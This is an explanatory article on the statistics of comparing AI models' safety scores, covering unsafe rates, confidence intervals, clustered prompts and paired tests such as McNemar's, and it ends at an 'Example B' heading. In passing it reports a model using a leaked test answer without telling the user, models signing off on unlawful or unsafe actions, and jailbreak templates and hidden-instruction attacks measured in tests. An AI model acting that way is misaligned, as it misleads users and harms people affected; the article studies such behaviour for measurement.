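# Comparing the safety evaluation scores of two AI models: statistical significance, severity and the size of a real difference

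## What a comparison of safety scores claims

A safety evaluation is a fixed procedure for scoring how often, or how badly, an AI model behaves unsafely across a set of prompts or scenarios. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and they usually compare the result with an earlier model's because a safety score is hard to interpret on its own. A model that helps with 4% of harmful requests may be careful or careless, depending on the requests. If the previous model helped with 6% of the same requests, the developer may announce that the new model is safer. Whether the two scores support that claim is mostly a question of statistics, and partly a question of what counts as evidence.

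The usual measure is the unsafe rate, the share of prompts or scenarios on which a grader marks the model's behavior as unsafe. The grader may be a person, a program that checks for one specific action, or another AI model.

Developers publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model that describes its capability and safety tests. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) treats the "model cards" that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as the baseline for such documents, and finds that documentation from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic has since diverged greatly in scope, depth and structure. Across 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. Because the documents have so little format in common, each developer also chooses its own wording for a comparison.

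### Three kinds of safety test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has good examples of the main kinds of test. Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is the general release, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 is the version for vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic, which trained the model, also ran most of the evaluations and described their results.

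A harmful-request test sends the model single messages that ask for something dangerous or forbidden, and the grader checks whether the reply helped. Anthropic's version covers 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product puts before the user's message), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the requests, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release, and 97.09% for Claude Mythos 5, the earlier model of the same class. The unsafe rates were therefore 5.33%, 3.66% and 2.91%. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, so "unsafe" covers a broad range of replies. Many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer.

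An agent scenario test gives the model tools and a task. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the outside world, and assigned it 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse. The model could work through the screen or typed commands. It refused 85.71% of the tasks, equivalent to 96 of the 112. Mythos 5 had the same refusal rate, and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. With so few tasks, one changed decision moves the score by about 0.9 percentage points.

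An AI-graded behavior audit follows a fixed procedure, but the conversations vary. One AI model, the investigator, receives a short scenario description and improvises a conversation with the model being tested. It plays the user, sets up tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A second model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, including cooperation with misuse, deception of users, and spoken signs of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these investigations on each tested model, using about 2,100 scenario descriptions. Mythos 5 was the judge and one of the two investigators.

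The audit reports average scores on a scale up to 10, not unsafe rates. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content, which brings the average closer to zero. Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

### How the September 2026 card words its comparisons

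Most comparative phrases in the card amount to one of four claims: the new model is better, worse, no worse, or the same.

| Anthropic's wording | What it compares | Scores, new against old | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an improvement over" | Overall misaligned behavior in the audit, against Mythos 5 | Lower average score | Better |
| "slight regression" | The same audit score, against Opus 5 | Higher average score | Worse |
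| "matched or improved on" | Resistance to instructions that attackers hide in material an agent reads, against Fable 5 | Successful attacks: 9.26% against 9.70% in coding, 0.07% against 2.50% in computer use | No worse |
| "comparable" | Refusal of harmful computer tasks, against Mythos 5 | 85.71% against 85.71% | The same |
| "within the margin of error" | Appropriate handling of long conversations on child safety, against recent models | 84% against 89% for Mythos 5 | The same |
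| "within error bars" | Correct minus incorrect answers to factual questions, against Mythos 5 | Slightly lower | The same |

The first two rows describe the same score. Mythos 5.1 did worse on the audit than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5, so "regression" and "improvement" are both accurate, but either word alone is incomplete.

"Comparable" is harder to interpret because it covers quite different situations. In the computer-task test, the two scores were identical. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model responded appropriately 60% of the time and Mythos 5 54%, each with a printed margin of 14 points, and Anthropic called overall performance in that area comparable. Anthropic also called the new model's performance comparable on single requests about disordered eating, where its harmless rate was 95.69%, against 97.88% for Mythos 5. That 2.2-point drop is larger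 than the 1.7-point gap to Opus 5 on harmful requests as a whole, which Anthropic did report as a weaker result. It also means the unsafe rate roughly doubled, from 2.12% to 4.31%. Anthropic may have had good reasons to think the extra failures were mild, but readers can't learn those reasons from the word "comparable".

The card sometimes gives its reason for calling two models comparable. In one test of hidden instructions, attackers succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. Anthropic calls the two models comparable because the difference is "not distinguishable from noise". Here "comparable" means that the test failed to find a difference, which is much weaker than finding that there is none.

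In one coding test, the answer had leaked into the model's files. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time, more often than three earlier models, though Anthropic adds that these differences are not statistically significant "due to the small sample size". A bigger test might have confirmed the gap or might equally have shown it to be due to chance. The small test cannot settle which, although Anthropic's explanation suggests that a bigger one would have confirmed the gap.

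### The four claims, stated exactly

All of these claims concern true rates, and a test delivers only observed ones. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explains the distinction by imagining that the questions in a test come from a much larger "question universe". The observed score is the average over the questions that happened to be in the test; the quantity of interest is the average over the whole universe. Write *d* for the new model's true unsafe rate minus the old model's. Then:

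- **Better** means *d* < 0.
- **Worse** means *d* > 0.
- **No worse** means *d* < *m*, where *m* is a margin, the largest increase that would not matter for the decision at hand.
- **The same** means −*m* < *d* < *m*.

"No worse" and "the same" need the margin because no finite test can reliably detect every small difference, so none can show that two rates are exactly equal. If a developer writes "comparable" without stating how large an increase would make the word wrong, nobody can check the claim. With a margin, the claims can also overlap. If *m* is 1 percentage point and the true rate has risen by 0.3 points, the new model is both worse and, for practical purposes, the same.

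### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim being tested. In model comparisons this is usually that the two true rates are equal. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the calculation also depends on every other assumption behind the analysis, including that nobody chose the result for presentation because of its p-value. A small p-value is therefore a sign that the data fit the null hypothesis and these assumptions badly as a set, but it does not show which of them is wrong.

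The significance level is a cut-off, usually 0.05, that the analyst sets before seeing the data. A result is called "statistically significant" if its p-value is at or below that cut-off.

A significance test can produce a false positive (type I error), which is a declared difference between models whose true rates are equal, or a false negative (type II error), which is a real difference that the test misses. The significance level limits false positives. At a level of 0.05, if the test's assumptions hold, equal models will produce a significant difference in no more than 5% of repeated comparisons. The level sets no comparable limit on false negatives, which depend on the size and design of the test and on how large the real difference is. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size. At 80% power, a common target, a test will miss a difference of that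 size 20% of the time. Power depends on the stated size, so a test with ample power to detect a ten-point rise in the unsafe rate may have very little power to detect a one-point rise.

A significance test suits a developer who wants to report an improvement, because it guards against false alarms. But a developer who wants to report no regression benefits when the test misses a real one, and a small test often does. Anyone judging a claim of "no worse" therefore also needs to know the test's severity, which is the probability that it would have given a less favorable result if the claim were false.

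A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in a score in the same units as the score. It is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated evaluations, usually 95%. That percentage describes the method over many uses, not the chance that a particular interval contains the true value. The standard 95% interval, given in Anthropic's 2024 post, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance alone. An interval for the difference between two models is more informative than the label "not significant". If it runs from a fall of one point to a rise of three, the test has not found a difference, but it has not ruled out a three-point rise either.

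A p-value is calculated by assuming that the two models are equal, so it cannot be the probability that they are equal. A p-value of 0.04 is often misread as a 4% chance of no real difference. The probability that two models are equal after a significant result also depends on how common real differences are. Suppose a developer compares 1,000 pairs of models, of which 900 have equal true rates and 100 differ by an amount that the test detects with 80% power. At the 0.05 level, the equal pairs produce about 45 significant results and the others about 80. About 36% of these 125 significant results therefore come from pairs with equal true rates.

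Training only partly prevents this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians. One widely used questionnaire presents six false statements about a significant result. In one study that used it, 80.0% of methodology instructors, 89.7% of research psychologists and every psychology student accepted at least one of the statements.

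The opposite mistake, reading a large p-value as proof of no difference, is more harmful for a word like "comparable". Greenland and colleagues point out that a large p-value often means only that the data do not distinguish between many competing hypotheses. The two successful attacks against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5 are compatible with equal rates, but they fit even better with a rate for Fable 5.1 that is two-fifths of Opus 5's. Presenting results as confidence intervals helps somewhat. In research on Australian university students that Lytsy and colleagues describe, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

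A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how safely models behave when used directly and when run inside a scaffold, the software that lets a model plan and use tools. A scaffold called ReAct made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017), but a separate test found that the difference was within the study's equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in either direction. The scaffold did change behavior, but someone who cares only about shifts of more than two points could ignore the change.

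### Two invented comparisons

In each of the following examples, a developer gives the same 500 prompts to an old model and a new one, and a grader marks every response safe or unsafe. Because both models answered the same prompts, each table can group the prompts by how the two responses were marked.

**Example A: the unsafe rate falls from 6.0% to 3.6%**

| | New model unsafe | New model safe | Total |
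|---|---|---|---|
| Old model unsafe | 10 | 20 | 30 (6.0%) |
| Old model safe | 8 | 462 | 470 |
| Total | 18 (3.6%) | 482 | 500 |

**Example B: the unsafe rate rises from 4.0% to 4.8%**

| | New model unsafe | New model safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model unsafe | 8 | 12 | 20 (4.0%) |
| Old model safe | 16 | 464 | 480 |
| Total | 24 (4.8%) | 476 | 500 |

The developer would like to use the scores in Example A to claim that the new model is safer, and those in Example B to claim that it is no worse.

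## Where the noise in a safety score comes from

In Example A, the old model answered 30 of the 500 prompts unsafely. If the developer ran the same test again the next day, the count could easily be 27 or 34, because a language model generates its answers partly at random. A different set of 500 prompts would also have changed the count, since some prompts are harder to refuse than others. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, also lists hardware, test environments and the evaluation procedure as sources of random variation. The usual formula for the standard error accounts for all this variation only under assumptions that often don't hold in safety tests.

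### The standard error of one score

Recent work on the subject mostly builds on Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind the Anthropic post that described a "question universe". Miller treats the prompts as independent random draws from that universe and splits the score on prompt *i* into two parts:

*sᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *εᵢ*

In a safety test, *sᵢ* is 1 if the grader marks the answer unsafe and 0 if not. The prompt's mean, *xᵢ*, is the share of unsafe answers the model would give if it answered that prompt many times. The remainder, *εᵢ*, is the random variation between answers, which averages to zero. For a prompt with a mean of 0.3, *εᵢ* is 0.7 for the 30% of answers that are unsafe and −0.3 for the rest.

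Because *εᵢ* averages zero whatever the prompt's mean is, the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

Var(*s*) = Var(*x*) + E[*σᵢ*²]

Var(*x*) measures how much the prompts differ from one another. E[*σᵢ*²] is the variance between answers to the same prompt, averaged over the prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise. With yes-or-no grading, *σᵢ*² equals *xᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*), which is zero for a prompt the model always refuses and largest for one it answers unsafely half the time. Dividing the sum of the two variances by the number of prompts, *n*, and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average score.

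With one yes-or-no answer per prompt, the two variances always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the unsafe rate, so the analyst doesn't need to know them separately. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the old model in Example A, that is √(0.06 × 0.94/500), or 1.06 percentage points.

| Model | Unsafe rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, old | 6.0% | 1.06 points | 3.9% to 8.1% |
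| Example A, new | 3.6% | 0.83 points | 2.0% to 5.2% |
| Example B, old | 4.0% | 0.88 points | 2.3% to 5.7% |
| Example B, new | 4.8% | 0.96 points | 2.9% to 6.7% |

The intervals overlap in both examples, but the models may still differ. Because both models answered the same prompts, a paired test can detect a smaller difference than comparing two separate intervals can.

The formula works badly when unsafe answers are very rare. For the two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, it gives a 95% interval from −0.03% to 0.17%, which includes impossible negative success rates. With no successes, it would give a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved the model safe. The Wilson interval, which *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) uses for proportions, avoids both problems. For two successes in 2,800 attempts, it runs from 0.02% to 0.26%.

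### Asking each prompt several times

A developer can reduce the noise between answers by sending each prompt *K* times and using the average as that prompt's score. The variance between answers then falls to *σᵢ*²/*K*, but the variance between prompts does not change.

Miller works out the gain for a test in which the prompts' means spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of that uniform distribution is 1/12. The average of *x*(1 − *x*) over the same range is 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6. With *K* answers per prompt, the total is therefore

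1/12 + 1/(6*K*) = (1/12)(1 + 2/*K*)

With a single answer this comes to 1/4, so *K* answers per prompt reduce the variance to (1 + 2/*K*)/3 of its single-answer value. That fraction is two-thirds for two answers, half for four and four-ninths for six. It can't fall below one-third however many answers are used, so the standard error can't fall below about 58% of its single-answer value.

Safety tests rarely look like this, because most prompts draw a refusal nearly every time. How much repeats help then depends on the pattern behind the few failures. One answer per prompt can't show whether a 6% unsafe rate means that every prompt has a 6% chance of an unsafe answer, or that 6% of the prompts draw one every time and the rest never do. In the first case, all the variance is between answers to the same prompt, and asking each prompt ten times would cut the standard error from 1.06 points to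 0.34. In the second, repeats wouldn't reduce it at all.

The real case probably lies between these two. Suppose that a tenth of the prompts are borderline, with a 60% chance of an unsafe answer, and that the model always refuses the rest. The unsafe rate is still 6%. The variance between prompts is 0.0324 and the variance between answers to the same prompt is 0.0240, so ten answers per prompt would reduce the standard error to 0.83 points.

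Larsen's measurements look closer to this borderline case than to either extreme. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). An AI grader labeled each answer a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At the highest temperature, 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one label across the five runs, depending on the model. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers across all temperatures agreed. The instability was concentrated in a few kinds of request, affecting 89% of the 112 prompts involving copyrighted material but none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larger models may be steadier than these.

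Some of that variation came from the grader. For one model at temperature zero, at least 9 of the 81 prompts that changed label did so because of the grader alone. Random grading errors are part of *εᵢ*, and averaging over repeats reduces their effect, provided the grader judges each answer afresh. If the grader makes the same mistake every time, it adds a bias that repeats don't remove.

Several answers to one prompt are not independent draws, so Miller warns against counting each as a separate observation. If the developer collects ten answers to each of 500 prompts and mistakenly puts *n* = 5,000 into the formula, the standard error in the borderline case comes out as 0.34 points instead of the correct 0.83. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, uses the unique prompt as its unit of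 analysis, "never the individual generation". Where it had 670 answers to 52 prompts, it based its intervals on the 52 prompts.

The reverse mistake is to run the whole test several times and report the spread of the scores as the full uncertainty. Wang notes that every run uses the same questions, so the spread includes only the noise between answers. In the borderline case, repeated single-answer runs would show a standard deviation of about 0.69 points, while the full standard error is 1.06. Repeated runs are still often worthwhile. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when both models take the same test, the noise between answers usually exceeds the noise between questions.

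### Why a lower temperature is no remedy

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which removes the noise between repeated answers to the same prompt. Miller advises against using it for this purpose, because it can increase the variance between prompts. Suppose a test has one-token answers and the prompts' mean scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, every prompt with a mean above one-half always scores 1, and every prompt below it always scores 0. The variance between prompts triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature. The total variance is therefore unchanged, and the developer can no longer reduce it by repeating each prompt.

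Setting the temperature to zero can also change the score itself. If the questions' mean scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 2/3 at the normal temperature and 3/4 at zero. The distortion could be far worse in a safety test. If every prompt had a 6% chance of an unsafe one-token answer, a model that fails 6% of the time in use would give no unsafe answers at temperature zero and get a perfect score. The effect is less clear-cut for longer answers, but Larsen found that the compliance rate still changed with temperature. It was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, perhaps because the answers became less coherent.

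Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove the noise. In Larsen's tests, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts still changed label between runs, probably because of small differences in how graphics chips carry out arithmetic and because the grader was inconsistent. A developer whose product runs at temperature zero should still test it at that setting. For one-token answers, Miller's better alternative is to read the probability of each answer directly from the model, which leaves no sampling noise. Most safety tests can't use this method because the grader has to judge a full reply or a sequence of actions.

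### Prompts that share a template

The calculations above treat every prompt as an independent draw, but safety test sets often contain groups of similar prompts. For example, many prompts may share a jailbreak template, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards, such as a role-play in which the model has no rules, with a gap where the tester inserts a harmful request. Suppose the developer in Example A had built the 500 prompts by inserting 50 requests into each of 10 templates. The old model will probably refuse most of the 50 requests in a template it has learned to resist, and it will comply with many of them in a template it hasn't. After the first few results from a template, the rest are fairly predictable, so they add little information.

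Statisticians call such a family a cluster. Miller's correction starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of prompts in the same cluster:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) )

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts *i* and *j* that share a cluster, and *s̄* is the average score. When both prompts score above the average, or both below it, the product is positive and the standard error grows. If prompts in a cluster are no more alike than any others, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. If prompts in a cluster always give the same result, each cluster counts as a single observation.

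For planning, a shortcut from survey sampling is easier to use. Suppose every cluster contains *m* prompts, and let *ρ* be the correlation between two prompts in the same cluster. Each prompt then contributes its own variance plus a share *ρ* of that variance for each of its *m* − 1 neighbors. The variance of the average is therefore larger than the ordinary formula gives by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

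This factor is called the design effect. With 50 prompts per template, even a modest *ρ* of 0.2 gives a design effect of 10.8. The standard error of the old model's score would rise from 1.06 points to about 3.5, and the 500 prompts would be only as informative as about 46 independent ones.

The correction varies a great deal between tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without. On RACE-H, another reading test, the figures were 0.51 and 0.46, so clustering hardly mattered. MGSM, which translates the same math questions into several languages, was in between, at 1.62 and 0.86. A safety test that translates each harmful request into several languages has the same structure as MGSM.

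Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the effect directly by repeatedly drawing tests from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school math problems in which each template produces many variants. A small math model answered the problems. Every test had 100 problems, and only the number of templates changed.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% interval contains the true score | Interval from resampling whole templates |
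|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13 to 14 points wide in every row, so a reader could not have told from its width that it was unreliable. With ten templates, the interval labeled 95% contained the true score only slightly more than half the time.

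Qiu's estimate of *ρ* was 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 7.7 for ten problems per template and a standard error 2.8 times as large. The measured ratio was 3.5. The 100-template tests used a good part of a limited supply of templates, so their scores varied less than they would have with an unlimited supply. At such a high *ρ*, more problems per template add little precision, and going from 5 to 10 lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

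The last column shows the limits of correcting after the fact. That method resamples whole templates from the completed test to see how much the score moves, but ten templates are too few to show how templates differ. Qiu did better by estimating *ρ* from separate questions and widening the ordinary interval to match, which brought its coverage to between 93% and 98%. A safety team could estimate *ρ* from earlier models' results, although it depends on the model as well as the test. On a coding test, where the clusters were software repositories, the typical *ρ* was only about 0.04.

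Clustering clearly occurs in safety evaluations too, though jailbreak templates may not behave like math templates. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter and agree with users, gave the same 350 prompts to eight model variants under three sets of safeguards. The correlation within a prompt was only 0.171, but each prompt had about 25 responses, so the design effect was 5.15. The 8,830 responses therefore carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. Correcting for this did not change the direction of any main effect.

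*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, closely resembles the jailbreak example. Its 480 prompts consist of 24 scenarios, each in 20 versions that combine four ways of eliciting an answer with five styles of wording. The analysis uses the 24 scenario averages rather than the 480 individual results. Clustering matters less when the clusters are small and numerous. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a test of image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts derived from 1,452 underlying harms. Its main gap was 0.82 calculated by prompt and 0.80 by cluster, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.86. Anthropic's behavior audit had roughly two conversations per scenario description, so clustering by description could at most double the variance.

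### Ten prompts, 240 answers each

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) fine-tuned models on different sets of principles in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. One of their safety tests is an extreme case. It has ten scenarios, each set in a different invented company. In each scenario, an internal expert has warned in writing that a planned action is unlawful or unsafe, management has overruled the warning, and the model must decide whether to sign off. Each scenario is a single prompt, which every model answered about 240 times.

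A version of Mistral Large trained to defer to human authority signed off in 82.9% of its answers, compared with 78.2% for a version trained only to be helpful. Treating the 2,400 answers per version as independent would give a p-value of about 0.00004. But as Del Pinal and colleagues write about another model, "ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations". Their pooled test uses the prompt as the unit and compares the two versions' rates on each of the ten prompts, which gives a p-value of 0.30.

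The two p-values differ because the gap between the models varies from scenario to scenario. The deferential model agreed to release a contaminated batch of food far more often than the other model (89.2% against 60.0%), but agreed to impose unlawful terms on customers less often (38.3% against 55.0%). Its rate was higher in five scenarios and lower in the other five. With 240 answers each, the separate rates are quite precise, but either model could have the higher rate in an eleventh scenario.

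Ten prompts can be enough to detect a difference that is large and consistent. In the same test on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, the deferential version signed off 63.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a version trained on virtue ethics. The p-value was about 0.0000003, even with the prompt as the unit of analysis.

### These prompts, or prompts like them

Safety testers write prompts by hand, choose the harms they worry about most, and often build a grid of scenarios and attack styles. They have no list of all possible harmful requests to sample from, so their prompts don't fit the assumption in Miller's model that prompts are a random sample from a population.

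*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is its performance across all similar questions. In a safety test, these correspond to the unsafe rate on the test's prompts and the unsafe rate across all similar prompts.

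The observed score estimates both, but with different standard errors. In the borderline case above, where a tenth of the prompts have a 60% chance of an unsafe answer, the standard errors would be roughly as follows.

| Claim | What changes if the test is repeated | Standard error, one answer per prompt | Standard error, ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| About these 500 prompts | The answers | 0.69 points | 0.22 points |
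| About prompts like these | The answers and the prompts | 1.06 points | 0.83 points |

In 95% of reruns on the same 500 prompts, a 95% interval of the first kind would contain the average of those prompts' own means. Its width depends only on the randomness of the answers, so the developer can make it as narrow as they like with enough repeats. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, likewise treats the choice of items as adding no uncertainty once an audit covers every item in a fixed benchmark. An interval of the second kind would contain the average for the whole population of prompts in 95% of repeats with fresh prompts. Repeating the same prompts can narrow this interval only to a certain width, and going below that width requires more prompts.

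According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the ordinary interval is valid for claims about questions like those in the benchmark, but too wide for claims about the benchmark itself. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on similar questions. In the ten company scenarios, for example, the deferential model signed off more often, and the 4.7-point gap is far too large to be chance variation between answers. The test still gives little reason to expect the same gap on other scenarios. A developer with only one answer per prompt can't calculate the narrower interval, because the data don't separate the variance between answers to the same prompt from the variance between prompts.

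Researchers disagree about which quantity a model comparison should target. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) counts "comparing two models on the same problems" among the proper uses of the fixed-prompt target. Wang thinks that target is wrong for most evaluations, because people care about the underlying ability, and would keep it for cases such as a driving theory test with published questions. In safety work, the fixed-prompt target suits a developer checking that it has fixed a list of known jailbreaks. But "the new model is safer" is normally a claim about requests that users and attackers haven't sent yet, so Wang's position seems the better default.

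The wider interval still has to refer to a population. For hand-written prompts, the most defensible choice is the prompts that the same testers would have produced by the same method. The standard error doesn't measure how closely those prompts resemble real use. In Qiu's coding example, choosing repositories with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each contained, shifted the average score by 3 to 4 points relative to the full benchmark.

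Deliberate selection can also make the ordinary interval too wide. When Qiu drew sets of math problems with a fixed mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the 95% intervals covered the true score 99% of the time. When the mix changed from draw to draw, they covered it only 58% of the time. A safety team that fixes the number of prompts in each policy area makes its score vary less in the same way, though the score then depends on the mix the team chose.

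Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and can give narrower intervals for the wider claim, though it needs more assumptions than a simple average. Neither this method nor a larger test turns a hand-picked set of prompts into a random one. If the developer in Example A wrote 5,000 independent prompts instead of 500, the standard error of the old model's score would fall from 1.06 points to 0.34. But if the writers had never thought of attacks that unfold over several messages, the larger test would miss those attacks too.

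## Testing the difference between two models

In Example A the unsafe rate fell by 2.4 percentage points, from 6.0% to 3.6%. To judge whether chance alone could explain this fall, the developer needs the standard error of the difference. The two common ways to calculate it lead to opposite conclusions about significance at the 5% level in this example.

### The unpaired test

Suppose first that each model had answered its own separate set of 500 prompts. The errors in the two scores would then be independent, and their variances would add up. Miller gives the resulting formula:

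SE(difference) = √(SE(old)² + SE(new)²)

The two standard errors were 1.06 and 0.83 points, so the standard error of the difference is 1.35 points. The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error, 2.4/1.35, or 1.78. If the true rates were equal, a z-score at least that far from zero in either direction would occur about 7.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.075. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.2 points to a fall of 5.0 points, which includes zero, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

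The unpaired test needs only the two scores and their standard errors, so outsiders can apply it to published results. For example, Anthropic reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model refused 93.75% of 112 harmful computer tasks, compared with 81.70% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both figures average runs with and without extended thinking (reasoning before the answer), so a cautious analysis counts each task once. The unsafe rates are 6.25% and 18.30%, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points, and the p-value is about 0.005.

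### The paired test

In Example A, though, both models answered the same 500 prompts, and the developer has the results for each one. A paired comparison starts by giving every prompt a difference score:

- −1 if only the old model's answer was unsafe (20 prompts)
- +1 if only the new model's answer was unsafe (8 prompts)
- 0 if both answers got the same grade (472 prompts)

The average is −12/500, the same fall of 2.4 points as before. Its standard error comes from the spread of the 500 difference scores. The average of their squares is 28/500, or 0.056, and subtracting the square of the average leaves a variance of 0.0554. The standard error is therefore √(0.0554/500), or 1.05 points. The 95% interval is a fall of between 0.3 and 4.5 points, which excludes zero.

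The paired standard error is smaller because some prompts are hard for both models. If the developer happened to draw an unusually hard set of prompts, both unsafe rates would rise and the difference between them would change much less. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes this shared noise. In Example A, both models were unsafe on 10 of the same prompts, whereas the expected number would have been about one if their failures were unrelated.

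Miller also writes the paired standard error in terms of the correlation between the two models' scores:

SE(paired) = √(SE(old)² + SE(new)² − 2 × SE(old) × SE(new) × correlation)

The correlation in Example A is 0.40, and pairing cuts the variance of the difference by 39%. An unpaired test would need about 820 prompts per model to be equally precise. When the two models' scores have the same variance, the share of the variance that pairing removes is exactly the correlation. (Miller's own worked example puts the saving at one-third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives one-half.)

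Pairing removes only the noise from the choice of prompts. Each model's answers to the same prompt also vary randomly, independently of the other model's, so this variation stays in the difference unless the developer runs each prompt several times. If the prompts share templates, the difference scores are also clustered, and the paired standard error needs the same kind of correction as the standard error of a single score.

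Only someone with the results for each prompt can run a paired test, so Miller recommends that developers publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever they compare models. Without these figures, few outsiders could replace the p-value of 0.075 with the more accurate answer. The paired test is the right one for Example A because of how the developer collected the data, and it would still be right if it had given the larger p-value.

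### McNemar's test

The standard paired test for yes-or-no grades is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the prompts on which the models disagree. The other 472 prompts add equally to both models' unsafe counts, so they don't affect which model has the higher rate.

If the true rates are equal, a disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is then the probability that 28 tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8. Of the 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible sequences, about 4.8 million, or 1.8%, contain eight heads or fewer. Doubling this to include sequences with eight tails or fewer gives p = 0.036.

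The paired standard error gives a z-score of 2.28 and a p-value of 0.023, somewhat lower than the p-value from the exact calculation. This lower p-value relies on a smooth normal curve, but the number of disagreements is always a whole number. The exact calculation is safer with so few disagreements.

Either way, the result is only just significant at the 5% level. If one of the 20 prompts had gone the other way, the split would have been 19 to 9 and the exact p-value 0.087. Although the test set has 500 prompts, the result depends on only 28 of them, and a single grading error could have made it non-significant.

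### Why overlapping intervals don't show that models are equal

The two models' separate 95% intervals in Example A overlap, yet the paired test found a difference.

Two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than the sum of the intervals' half-widths, which is 3.7 points in Example A. An unpaired test needs a difference of only 2.6 points for significance, and the paired test needs 2.1. Requiring a gap between the intervals is too strict because it allows for both scores being wrong by the full margin in opposite directions at once, which rarely happens. Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, not 0.05. That figure assumes independent samples with similar standard errors.

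Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a gap between the bars to mean that the difference is significant, because many charts show bars of one standard error either side of the score. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. For Example A, the bars would run from 4.9% to 7.1% and from 2.8% to 4.4%. There is a clear gap between them, but the unpaired p-value is 0.075. When two such bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.16. According to Arawjo, AI developers who plot error bars mostly use this kind, often without labelling them as such.

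A chart of two separate scores can't show the effect of pairing, so it is better to report the difference between the scores with its own interval.

### Example B

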